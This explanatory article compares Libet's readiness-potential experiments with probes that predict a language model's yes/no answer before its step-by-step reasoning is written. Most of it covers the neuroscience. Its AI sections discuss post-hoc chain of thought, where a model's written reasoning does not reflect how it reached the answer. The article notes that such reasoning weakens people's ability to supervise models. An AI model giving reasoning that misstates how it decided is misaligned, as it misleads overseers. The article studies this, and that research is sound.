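# Do decisions come before deliberation? Libet's experiments and early answers in language models

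## What is being compared?

Neuroscientists and AI researchers have both reported that recordings can show signs of a decision before it seems to be made. In 1983 the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked volunteers to make a small hand movement, such as flexing the wrist, whenever they chose. The volunteers also watched a spot circle a screen like a clock hand so they could report when they first felt the urge to move. According to Frith and Haggard's *Volition and the Brain* (2018), a slow change in brain activity began on average 635 milliseconds before the movement, while the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person consciously wills it.

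The newer finding concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", which invites the model to reason in writing before answering. On most kinds of question, the researchers could predict whether the model would end with yes or no using only numbers from inside it at that final colon, before it had written anything.

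In both Libet's experiments and language models, something measurable happens before what people ordinarily take to be the deciding (a felt urge in Libet's subjects, a written argument in the models). Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on how each measurement works and what "decision" means in each case.

### Recording the brain before a movement

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the voltage between electrodes on the scalp and a reference electrode. The signal from a single nerve cell is far too weak to detect this way. According to *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, a review of methods, the EEG signal comes from tens of thousands of cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that lie parallel and are active at the same time, so their small voltages add up. EEG can follow events that last only milliseconds, but it is much worse at locating them.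 *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* puts its spatial resolution at 10 to 20 millimetres. An electromyogram, or EMG, records voltages from a muscle in the same way and shows precisely when the muscle starts to contract.

The EEG before a single voluntary movement usually shows nothing special. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the signal of interest is about ten times weaker than the noise, meaning all the other activity that the electrodes pick up. Researchers therefore record many movements, line up the recordings on the moment of movement (time-locking) and average the voltages at each point in time. Activity that has no fixed relation to the movement is positive in some recordings and negative in others, so it tends to cancel, while activity that regularly accompanies the movement remains. If the noise in each recording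 is independent of the noise in the others, averaging reduces it by the square root of the number of recordings. For a signal a tenth the size of the noise, averaging 100 movements makes the two equal, and averaging 400 makes the signal twice as large as the noise. In practice, Schurger and colleagues note, researchers have needed more than 30 movements.

However, Fedorov, Levichkina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessment of a single trial impact on the amplitude* that averaging assumes a small response is present in every trial, hidden under the noise, whereas in complex brain networks a response may occur only under particular conditions. The shape of an average can also mislead. If the voltage jumped abruptly before every movement, but a full second before some and a tenth of a second before others, the average would be a gentle slope, even though no single recording contained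 one. A slope in the average therefore doesn't show what happened before any one movement.

Spontaneous movements posed a further problem. The experimenter knows when a flash or a tone will come and can start the averaging there, but a spontaneous movement comes without warning, and the brain activity of interest precedes it. Hans Helmut Kornhuber, a neurologist in Freiburg, and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke solved this in 1964. In *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*, Deecke describes how they recorded the EEG and the EMG together on magnetic tape, then turned the reels round and played the tape backwards. Each movement could then trigger the averaging computer, and the brain activity before it followed in reverse.

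The volunteers sat in an electrically shielded cage and bent a forefinger quickly, at irregular intervals and, as instructed, "out of free will". *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* adds that they had to leave 15 to 25 seconds between movements. In early traces, each averaged over several hundred movements by one person, the voltage began to drift slowly in the negative direction about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds before the movement. The drift was stronger over the side of the brain opposite the moving hand. As a control, the experimenter moved the finger by pulling a string over a pulley, and no such drift preceded the movement. Kornhuber and Deecke named the drift they had found the *Bereitschaftspotential*, in English the readiness potential (RP).

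Deecke regards the RP as the sign of planning, preparing and initiating a willed act. This is the classical interpretation, in which a chain of neural events gradually makes the motor cortex more excitable until a movement follows. The Freiburg experiments involved no clock and no reports of urges, and Kornhuber and Deecke began them convinced that people have a will of their own. The RP became evidence against free will only when Libet compared it with the W time, the clock time at which a participant reports first feeling the wish or urge to move.

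### Reading a model before it answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each token of the prompt enters the model as a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the list. Following *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), one can write the list h at a given token after layer ℓ as

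h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term processes the information already there. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

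Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at every token. Attention reaches only backwards, so only at the last token of a prompt does the model have access to the whole prompt. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, that token is the closing colon, which makes it the natural place to look for an early answer.

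A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing a token. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, eases that limit. A model asked for 17 × 24 may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68. Both figures are then part of the text it uses to compute later tokens, so it can build on them. Written reasoning can also help people supervise models, because it is far easier to read than activations, but for that it has to reflect how the model arrives at its answer. Cox and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the answer is determined before the reasoning starts.

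To look for such an answer, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict something from a model's activations. They ran a model on 500 questions, let it finish each time and noted whether its final answer was yes or no. They then averaged the activations at the colon separately for the questions that ended in yes and those that ended in no, and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is a direction in the space of activations that points from no towards yes. For 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations at the colon lined up with this direction and used that number as the probe's score. The probe has to predict the answer the model goes on to give, whether or not it is correct. The researchers randomised whether yes or no appeared as option A and grouped the results by meaning, so a probe could not succeed by detecting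 a preference for one letter.

Testing on new questions is essential because a classifier can fit the examples used to build it and still fail on others. Even with new questions, a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the solution from the activations, a known pitfall that *Undercurrent* (2026) mentions. A more complex probe can work out more by itself, which is one reason to prefer a simple one. Even a sound probe tests only whether information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out.

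The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three questions ended in yes, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two ended in no, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The yes has the higher score in five of the six possible yes-no pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cox and colleagues obtained values above 0.9 on most of their tasks.

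To obtain either an RP or a probe score, researchers sort recordings by what happened afterwards and then look back. But the two are early signs of rather different things. The RP concerns *when* someone moves, while the probe concerns *which* of two answers will come. The RP is also an average over many movements, all of which took place, whereas the probe gives each new question its own score.

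### Four meanings of "decision"

*Free Will and Neuroscience* observes that terms such as "conscious intention" and "free decision" have no clear, shared definition. The wording of the original reports does not settle what they mean. In a 1983 passage quoted by Schurger and colleagues, Libet's team left open whether the brain "decides" on the movement early or only prepares for it. One can prepare for something without having decided on it. At least four things are called decisions, and an early signal might indicate any of them.

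The weakest is a bias, a state that makes one outcome more likely without settling it. A wrist movement may be more likely at some moments than at others. In a model, the prompt may make yes more likely while the reasoning can still lead to either answer. A bias is enough for a probe to predict the answer better than chance. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of ending on yes for half of a set of questions and a 30 per cent chance for the other half. A probe that detected only this difference would reach an AUC of 0.7, even though no answer was settled yet.

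Someone who intends to flex a wrist has settled on doing so, rather than merely leaning towards it, but can still change their mind. Philosophers distinguish a proximal intention, to act now, from a distal one, to act later or under some condition. The distinction matters for Libet's task because his volunteers had agreed to make movements before any recording began. Deecke argues that this agreement was the real decision, and that repeating a stereotyped movement afterwards is not a suitable way to study it. *The performance of mind* similarly argues that the conscious intention to move the finger existed before the readiness potential (RP), and that only awareness of the exact timing comes late. Whether language models have intentions is disputed. The nearest counterpart would be an internal state that represents an answer and guides the text towards it, but that further reasoning could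 still overturn.

Strictly defined, a commitment is a state that later events can no longer change. For movements, Schurger and colleagues define a point of no return, after which a person can no longer withhold the muscle contraction. For a model, it would be the point in the text after which nothing in the remaining reasoning changes the answer. A prediction can be right even if the outcome could still have changed, so successful prediction does not establish commitment. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) use this point to criticize the common habit of treating a successful answer probe as proof that the model has committed to an answer.

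The W time is meant to capture the awareness of having decided. This awareness may come in degrees. *Action fluency and conscious intention* uses a model with two thresholds. In this model, people with a fairly low level of preparatory brain activity can tell that they were about to act if someone interrupts and asks them, but they need a higher level to notice and report the intention unprompted. Schurger and colleagues define a "decision to move" as a hypothetical neural event that leads to movement, whether or not a conscious event accompanies it. If a language model writes "so the answer is yes", that does not show that the model is aware of anything.

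The order of these events matters to law and philosophy because, as Frith and Haggard note, the law treats conscious intention as a condition of voluntary action and so of responsibility. How much it matters depends on what free choice requires, and philosophers hold three main views on this. Compatibilists think free choice is possible even if prior causes settle every choice. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine, think free choice exists and requires choices that prior causes do not settle. Free will sceptics deny that people have free will, at least the kind that would make them truly deserving of praise or blame.

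## What did Libet and his successors find in the brain?

To compare the RP with the wish to move, Libet needed a way to measure when the wish occurred. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) report experiments with six right-handed college students. One student's poor recordings yielded little usable data, so the results come from the other five.

### Timing a wish

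Each student sat in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen. After a get-ready tone, a spot of light began to circle the edge of the screen once every 2.56 seconds. The scale along the edge had 60 divisions, like a clock face, so each "second" lasted about 43 milliseconds. The student looked at the centre of the screen, waited for the spot to complete one circle, and abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any moment after that. The first electrical activity in the forearm muscle counted as time zero. Within a few seconds, the student reported where the spot had been at the moment in question.

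Each series had 40 such trials, and the researchers averaged the EEG across them to get one RP. They wanted the movements to be as spontaneous as possible, so in most sessions they told the students "to let the urge to act appear on its own" and not to plan when to move. After each series they asked whether any movement had come as a surprise, with no urge beforehand. Three of the five students reported some surprises, usually only a few in a series.

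The students timed three kinds of event, one kind per series. In W series they reported when they first became aware of wanting to move. In M series they reported when they became aware of actually moving. In S series they stayed still and reported when they felt a faint pulse, delivered to the back of the hand at an unpredictable moment.

The S series served as a check on the reports of W. Nobody can compare a report of W with the true time of the wish, because only the student has access to the wish. But the researchers knew when each pulse arrived, so they could measure how far each student misjudged it. On average, the students placed the pulse 47 milliseconds too early. If they misplaced their wishes by the same amount, the average W of 204 milliseconds before the movement should be about 150. This correction moves the wish closer to the movement, so it generally lengthens the time by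 which the RP comes first. One student tended to report the pulse too late, so for him the correction shortens that time. Critics of W reports have not accepted the underlying assumption that people misjudge a wish much as they misjudge a touch.

In the M reports, the students said they had moved, on average, 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active. Libet's team suggested that M reflects the brain's outgoing command rather than sensations from the moving hand. W still came more than 100 milliseconds before M on average, which the team took as evidence that the students could distinguish wanting to move from actually moving.

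### How far ahead the readiness potential began

The results depended on whether the students had planned ahead. In some series, they recalled that before at least a few of the 40 movements they had sensed they were going to move within the next second or so. In others, they said that every urge had come without warning. Libet's team also sorted the RPs into three types by shape. All times below are averages, in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

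| Type of series | Number of series | RP onset | W | Lead of RP over W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I: some preplanning | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
| Type II: no preplanning | 20 | 535 | 192 | about 350 |
| Type III: no preplanning, late RP | 5 | 270 | 183 | about 90 |

In type II series, the RP always began at least about 150 milliseconds before W. Frith and Haggard's figure of 635 milliseconds for the onset of the RP covers series of every type.

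The five type III series fit the usual account least well, because the RP led W by less than a tenth of a second. But the size of the lead depends on how one defines the start of the RP, which is a slow, bumpy curve. The onsets in the table are where two investigators, judging by eye, saw the main negative shift begin. The team also used a second measure, the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve remained. By that measure, the lead was about 330 milliseconds in both type II and type III series, and about 500 in type I, where it was shorter than the lead judged by eye.

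A more basic limit is that each series yielded 40 reports of W but only one averaged RP, so the researchers could not compare the two for any single movement. They found that no individual W report came before the onset of the averaged RP in 26 of 36 series, and that between one and three did in eight more. This makes it unlikely that a few odd reports produced the result.

Libet's team concluded that the brain's initiation of a spontaneous voluntary act "can and usually does begin unconsciously". They restricted this claim to acts of the kind they had studied, and called flexing a hand a very limited form of voluntary act. By "unconscious" they meant only that the person had no reportable experience of it, and they granted that the person might have forgotten an earlier phase of the urge. They thought the findings constrained conscious control without eliminating it. In their view, a person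 might still consciously veto an act that had begun unconsciously, or consciously initiate acts that follow deliberation, which the experiment had not examined.

Many laboratories have since used Libet's clock. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues review this work in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (2023). They say that later studies have generally confirmed the results, though only a few teams have repeated the whole experiment. One team that did so in 2018 found an average W about 105 milliseconds later than Libet's. Its participants also reported the skin pulse much later than Libet's students had, placing it after it arrived instead of before. The team suspected that the results differed because it had not trained people with S trials, as Libet had. The value of W therefore seems to depend on the procedure, even if its place after the start of the RP is more stable.

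Triggiani and colleagues also describe a 1990 experiment that shows an RP can occur without a conscious wish to move. Eight people counted backwards in threes from 3521 while experimenters watched for small movements of the wrist or fingers. RPs preceded even the movements that participants didn't notice making, although these RPs were smaller than those before conscious movements.

### Does the readiness potential cause the urge?

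The RP could come before the urge without causing it, and Libet's own averages hint that this is so. In series with some preplanning, the RP began almost half a second earlier than in the type II series, but W was only about 40 milliseconds earlier. If the RP caused the urge, one would expect an earlier RP to go with an earlier urge.

In 1999 Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this expectation by comparing trials within each participant. Eight people watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a key with the left or right index finger. In some blocks they used the same hand throughout, and in others they chose a hand on each trial. W came about 350 milliseconds before the key press in both conditions.

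Because the experiment used both hands, the experimenters could measure a second signal, the lateralized readiness potential (LRP). Kornhuber and Deecke had observed that the drift is stronger over the side of the brain opposite the moving hand. To calculate the LRP, researchers take the difference between the two sides for each hand, then combine these differences so that any constant difference between the sides cancels out. An LRP appears only once preparation favours one hand over the other, whereas an RP may reflect more general preparation.

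Haggard and Eimer split each person's trials into those with an earlier W, which averaged 530 milliseconds before the key press, and those with a later W, which averaged 179. The RP did not begin earlier on the early-W trials. If anything, it was a little larger on the late-W trials. The LRP did begin earlier on the early-W trials, at 906 milliseconds before the key press compared with 713. The researchers concluded that the RP could not be the unconscious cause of the urge, but that the process behind the LRP might be. They acknowledged that this pattern can't settle the matter, because a third process might drive both the LRP and the urge.

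They did not try to predict which hand a person would use, so the experiment gives no prediction accuracy to compare with chance. The LRP's lead over W is also uncertain. The onsets of 906 and 713 milliseconds came from fitting a curve to the LRP, a method that places the onset before the signal clearly stands out from the noise. When the researchers instead measured when the signal did stand out, the onsets were 377 milliseconds later on average. With that correction, the LRP starts at almost exactly the same time as W in trials with an early urge, and about 160 milliseconds before W in trials with a late urge.

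The link between the LRP and the urge has not held up well either. The original result came from eight people, and excluding either of two of them would have made it statistically insignificant. Another team repeated the analysis in 2013 with more participants and found no trial-to-trial link between the LRP and W. Frith and Haggard still cite the original result but point readers to the contrary evidence.

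### Predicting left or right

Neither Libet nor Haggard and Eimer predicted a choice before the person made it. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) tried to do this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of nerve-cell activity. The blood takes several seconds to respond, and the scanner took only one image every two seconds, but fMRI can locate activity to within a few millimetres, far more precisely than EEG.

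Participants lay in the scanner watching letters that changed every half second. They had to relax and, when they felt the urge, choose the left or right button and press it immediately. They also had to remember the letter on the screen when they consciously chose. The letters replaced Libet's clock, partly because an unpredictable sequence avoids some errors that people make with rotating objects. After each press, participants selected the letter they remembered from the last three shown, or a hash sign if it was not among them. They waited about 22 seconds on average before pressing, and in almost nine out of ten cases they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

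The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of left and right presses without people keeping count, so they tested 36 volunteers outside the scanner and invited 14 of those who balanced the two buttons without being told to. They later excluded two, one for pressing the right button too often and one for choosing the hash sign on about a quarter of the trials, which suggested that many of that person's presses were not spontaneous.

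Soon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict left or right presses from patterns of brain activity. Each classifier used a small spherical cluster of points, and the clusters were spread throughout the scanned parts of the brain. The method resembles the probes that Cox and colleagues used on language models. Activity in two regions predicted the choice long before the reported decision: the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area around the precuneus, towards the back on the inner surface. The frontopolar patterns were already predictive seven seconds before the participants reported deciding. After allowing for the slow blood response, the researchers estimated that the lead was up to ten seconds.

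The early predictions were right in about 55 to 60 per cent of cases, according to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a later review. Guessing would be right half the time. Soon and colleagues showed that this small difference from chance was statistically reliable.

Information theory offers a way to say how small it is. A balanced choice between two buttons takes one bit to settle, a bit being the information in the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. If a prediction is right with probability p, and errs equally often in both directions, the number of bits it supplies is

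I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.5 the result is zero, and for p = 1 it is one. For an accuracy of 60 per cent, the two logarithmic terms are 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 = −0.442 and 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = −0.529, so

I = 1 − 0.442 − 0.529 = 0.029.

The prediction therefore supplies about 0.03 bits of the one bit needed. At 55 per cent it supplies less than 0.01.

That small amount could arise in more than one way. Every choice might have begun with a slight lean, so that people pressed the favoured button six times in ten. Or the brain might have fully settled one choice in five, while the classifier guessed at chance on the other four. The accuracy would then also be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. fMRI is also imprecise, and a finer recording might extract more information from the same brain. The result is therefore good evidence of an early bias, but it can't show that the brain had decided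 seven seconds ahead.

Soon and colleagues argued that the bias was not left over from the previous trial. A trace of the last press could help predict the next one if people tended to switch buttons, but the lengths of runs on the same button looked like those of a random sequence. The predictive information also appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial had ended and grew stronger with time, whereas a leftover should fade. In 2011, Bode, He and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, repeated the task with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*. They again focused on the frontopolar cortex, as the candidate source of such decisions.

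Soon and colleagues also tried to predict when people would press. Activity in the supplementary motor area (SMA), which helps to prepare movements, and the neighbouring pre-SMA gave information about the timing up to five seconds ahead. The frontopolar cortex and precuneus did so only just before the decision. Different parts of the brain thus seem to shape *which* button someone presses and *when*. The researchers trace the RP to the SMA, which links it to the timing of the press, so the fMRI finding about which button people press is not simply Libet's result with a longer lead.

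### Listening to single neurons

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, used a much more direct method. They recorded the firing of 1,019 individual nerve cells or small groups of cells in 12 patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes deep in the patients' brains to find where the seizures began, and fine wires at the tips of the electrodes picked up the firing. Such recordings are rare in humans, and the doctors chose where to put the electrodes based only on medical need.

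The patients performed Libet's task on a laptop, pressing a key with the right index finger and then moving the clock hand back to where it had been when they first felt the urge. On average, W came 193 milliseconds before the key press, close to Libet's figure. In the medial frontal lobe, the inner surface that includes the SMA, 128 of 760 units sped up or slowed their firing in the last 400 milliseconds before W. Only 55 had changed their firing rate a second before W, so the number grew as the reported urge approached. Changes were much rarer in the temporal lobe, where they occurred in about as many cells as expected by chance.

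The recordings also let Fried and colleagues examine single trials, which Libet's averages had hidden. They fitted curves to the firing and found gradual changes in some trials and abrupt jumps in others.

A classifier using 256 neurons from the SMA reached an accuracy above 80 per cent as early as 700 milliseconds before W, where chance was 50 per cent. By the formula above, 80 per cent amounts to about 0.28 bits, nearly ten times as much as 60 per cent. But the two figures are for different tasks. Soon's classifier had to tell left from right, whereas Fried's had to tell whether a short stretch of activity came from just before W or from a baseline period more than two seconds before it. Fried's classifier was given only trials that ended in a movement, so its accuracy indicates how well it could detect a departure from baseline, but not how often the same departure occurs when no movement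 follows.

The number of neurons is another reason for caution. No patient had 256 electrodes in the SMA, so the researchers pooled cells from different patients and sessions as if they had recorded them all at once. This assumes that the cells vary independently. In one session, they recorded 37 units simultaneously, and with these alone the accuracy was 73 per cent half a second before W.

Fried and colleagues then had a classifier slide along each recording to find W without being given its location. It found a W on 98 per cent of trials, on average 152 milliseconds before the reported time, but the errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds. In three patients who could also choose which hand to use, the activity predicted the chosen hand well above chance, although the sample was small. The researchers suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined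 firing of such cells crosses a threshold, but they acknowledge that they did not show that the firing causes the feeling.

### Can a person still stop?

Soon's team did not claim in 2008 to have ruled out free will. In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, they said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse a decision the brain had prepared. Libet had already proposed an answer to the second question. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he argued that the conscious will can stop voluntary acts but does not start them. In his account, unconscious processes produce urges, and consciousness lets some proceed and vetoes the rest. He noted that this fits ordinary morality, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do.

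Libet's proposed veto is possible only if the urge becomes conscious early enough for the person to stop the movement. With the correction from the S series, the urge becomes conscious about 150 milliseconds before the muscle starts to contract. According to Libet, the motor cortex is already activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord during the last 50 milliseconds, and the rest of the cortex can no longer intervene. That leaves about 100 milliseconds for a veto.

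Libet had some evidence that people can use this interval. The students sometimes reported suppressing an urge to move. But the computer saved the EEG only when triggered by muscle activity, which a suppressed movement doesn't produce, so there was no RP to examine. Libet's team therefore asked people to prepare to move at a prearranged clock time and then call the movement off 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. A large RP appeared even though no movement followed. This shows that preparation need not end in action, but not that people can veto a spontaneous urge, because they had planned the movement for a set time.

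The veto may also begin unconsciously. Libet's earlier experiments had led him to think that awareness of anything requires about half a second of suitable brain activity. If so, the brain activity needed for awareness of a decision to veto would start well before the urge became conscious. Libet accepted that unconscious processes might supply the considerations behind a veto and might even be necessary for being aware of it, but he held that they need not determine which way the decision goes. His main argument was that no theory of mind and brain rules this out and no experiment had shown otherwise. That leaves the idea possible but gives little positive reason to believe it. Others replied that a veto with an unconscious origin would still be the person's own choice. Libet disagreed because he thought people are not responsible for what they cannot consciously control.

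Researchers needed a way to interrupt a spontaneous movement after its RP had started. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues did this with a brain-computer interface, a system that analyses a person's EEG and responds to it in real time. In his doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016), which includes the study, Schultze-Kraft asks whether the RP sets off a chain of events that nobody can cancel and, if not, whether there is a point of no return.

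In the experiment, as *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, participants played a game against a computer. After a green light came on, they waited about two seconds and could then press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before the light turned red. A red light meant they had to stop, even if they were about to move. In the first phase, the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the EEG from this phase to train a classifier to recognise each participant's RP. After that, the computer turned the light red when it detected an RP, so the signal to stop tended to arrive just as the person was preparing to move.

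Participants could often still cancel the movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it came later, they could not avoid starting to move. Researchers have to infer this limit from the movements that people failed to cancel, because a cancelled movement has no starting time. The classifier was also imperfect, so when the light turned red and no movement followed, the person may have stopped or the computer may have raised a false alarm. The Berlin group that ran the study writes in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next.

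*Probing for Intentions* compares the 200 milliseconds with an estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who instead played tones at random moments and asked people to hold back if they were about to move. They put the point of no return about 130 milliseconds before the movement. People generally react faster to sounds than to lights, which may account for part of the difference.

If an urge becomes conscious only 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement, and stopping takes 200 milliseconds, as it does after a red light, Libet's veto will usually come too late. But those 200 milliseconds include the time needed to see the light and recognise it as a signal to stop, so people may be able to stop faster in response to their own urges. The duel did not test this, since the reason to stop always came from the machine. It also did not test whether a decision to stop has unconscious beginnings of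 its own.

The duel experiment counts strongly against the idea that the readiness potential (RP) marks a commitment in the strict sense. For several hundred milliseconds after an RP had begun, participants could still hold back the foot movement if they saw a red light.

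## Is the readiness potential the trace of a decision?

People can still stop after a readiness potential (RP) has begun, but the RP might be the trace of an unconscious decision that they are free to revise. For more than forty years, few researchers questioned this kind of interpretation. Then *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposed that most of the RP comes before any decision. On this account, the RP appears largely because researchers select the moments when people moved and average the brain activity leading up to them.

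### A noisy quantity and a threshold

The idea comes from research on perception. When someone has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, the brain seems to add up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, which triggers the answer. Libet's task provides no evidence about when to move. Schurger and colleagues suggested that the brain still uses the same mechanism, with its own background activity in place of evidence. They modelled this with a leaky stochastic accumulator, a running total that fluctuates randomly, decays over time, and triggers a movement when it crosses a threshold.

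The quantity, x, starts each trial at zero and changes according to

dx = (I − kx)dt + c dB.

A movement follows when x first reaches the threshold, β.

The constant I is the drift, a steady upward push on x. It represents the pressure to move at some point soon, which arises because participants know that every trial has to end with a movement. It is the model's closest equivalent of their distal intention. The term kx is the leak, which removes a fixed share of x per second, so x drains faster the higher it gets. The last term is noise. Over a short time dt, dB is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt, so it pushes x up as often as down. The constant c sets the strength of the noise.

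The researchers ran the model in one-millisecond steps, with I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and β = 0.298. In one step, the drift adds 0.00011 to x, while the noise typically moves it up or down by about 0.003. But random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time, while the drift's grows in proportion to time. Without the leak, over ten seconds the drift would add 1.1 and the noise would typically add or subtract about 0.3.

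Without noise, x would stop changing once the drift and the leak were equal. That happens when I = kx, so x settles at I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. With noise, x wanders around this level. To find out how far, let V be the variance of its distance from I/k. In a short step dt, the leak multiplies that distance by (1 − k dt), which multiplies the variance by (1 − k dt)², or approximately 1 − 2k dt. The noise adds c² dt. The loss and the gain balance when 2kV = c², so the standard deviation is

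√V = c/√(2k) = 0.1/√1 = 0.1.

The threshold is 0.298 − 0.22 = 0.078 above the usual level of x, or only 0.78 standard deviations, so an ordinary fluctuation is enough to set off a movement. If crossing the threshold didn't trigger a movement, x would spend about a fifth of its time above it. Doubling the threshold would put it nearly four standard deviations above the usual level, and x would almost never reach it.

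### How averaging produces the ramp

Jumps at scattered times are not the only thing that can put a slope into an average. The accumulator produces one through selection.

Suppose we simulate thousands of trials and look at them once x has had time to reach its usual level. If we line the paths up on an arbitrary moment and average them, the rises cancel the falls and we get a flat line at about 0.22. If we instead line them up on the moment when each path first reaches the threshold, they all have the same value there, 0.298, because that is how we chose the moment. A tenth of a second earlier they can't have been far below it, since the noise typically moves x by only about 0.03 in that time. Many seconds earlier, some paths were high and others low, almost regardless of when they would later cross, so the average is close to the usual level. The average therefore has to climb in between,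 and it climbs smoothly because the wobbles in individual paths cancel out.

The leak determines how far back the climb extends. If all we knew was that x had the value β at a certain moment, its expected value τ seconds earlier would be

I/k + (β − I/k)e^(−kτ).

With the fitted numbers, that gives 0.249 two seconds before the crossing, 0.267 one second before and 0.298 at the crossing, a curve that gets steeper. The true average is lower and rises more sharply at the end, because x must have stayed below the threshold until its first crossing. The RP is a negative voltage, so the curve looks much like an RP when turned upside down.

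No single path contains this ramp. Each one jitters and may have come close to the threshold several times before crossing it. These near misses don't show up in the average because the paths are lined up on the movement, and no movement followed a near miss. The same would happen with share prices. If we took the day each of a thousand shares first closed above 100 dollars and averaged their prices over the weeks before, the average would rise towards that day even if every price had moved at random.

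Selection of this kind could explain several earlier findings. In Kornhuber and Deecke's control with the string, the timing of the movements was unrelated to fluctuations in the volunteer's brain, so averaging should have left no drift, as they found. Schurger and colleagues also apply this explanation to the single neurons that Fried's team recorded. It may even explain why crayfish show a build-up of neural activity for one to two seconds before they start to walk. They would not need to plan their walks as people do, only to have similar slow fluctuations in their nervous systems.

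### Two tests of the model

Schurger and colleagues recorded the EEG of 16 people doing a version of Libet's task. On each of 50 trials, they waited for the clock to complete one three-second turn and then pressed a button with the thumb whenever they liked. Two participants showed no visible readiness potential, which left 14 for the comparison with the model.

The researchers kept c at 0.1 and, without using the EEG, chose the drift, leak and threshold that best reproduced how long people waited before pressing. They then averaged the simulated paths backwards from the crossing and compared the result with the average RP from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the press. The simulated curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the RP over that period (r² = 0.96). Slightly different parameter values fitted the RP less well.

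The figure is less impressive than it looks, because the average RP is a smooth curve and the researchers could stretch the simulated one vertically to match it. In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) removed the drift, lowered the threshold to compensate, and still obtained a curve shaped like an RP, but their version no longer matched people's waiting times. The 2012 model's real achievement is fitting both the RP and the waiting times with the same three numbers.

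In the second test, thirteen of the participants did another 150 trials in which a click might sound at any moment, telling them to press the button at once. If x is already high when the click comes, it has less far to rise to the threshold, and the response should be quick. So the model predicts that the fastest responses will follow a slow negative drift in the EEG that begins before the click, even though nobody could know that a click was coming. If the RP were preparation for one particular voluntary movement, there would be no reason to expect this drift.

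The researchers compared each person's fastest third of responses with the slowest third. In the last half second before the click, the EEG was indeed more negative on the fast trials. They also addressed two other explanations. Some people might have been about to move anyway when the click came, so participants had to say "coincidence" whenever that happened, and the researchers excluded those trials, about 4 per cent. Fast responses also did not come later in the trial than slow ones, as they should have if readiness built up steadily over a trial.

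The experiment gives good evidence that slow changes in the EEG affect how quickly people move when told to. Extending this result to unprompted movements is an inference. Schurger and colleagues wrote that their results show the RP *could* reflect spontaneous fluctuations, but do not show that it does.

### When the decision happens

If the model is right, the time at which the RP begins depends mainly on how slowly the fluctuations fade, and does not mark any event in the brain. Schurger and colleagues propose keeping the word "decision" for the threshold crossing, which they call the "neural decision to move now". They place it about 150 milliseconds before the button press, close to their participants' average W of 152 milliseconds. On this account, there is no half-second gap between the brain's decision and the person's awareness of it. The earlier fluctuation was not a decision, because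 the same fluctuation could have occurred without a movement after it.

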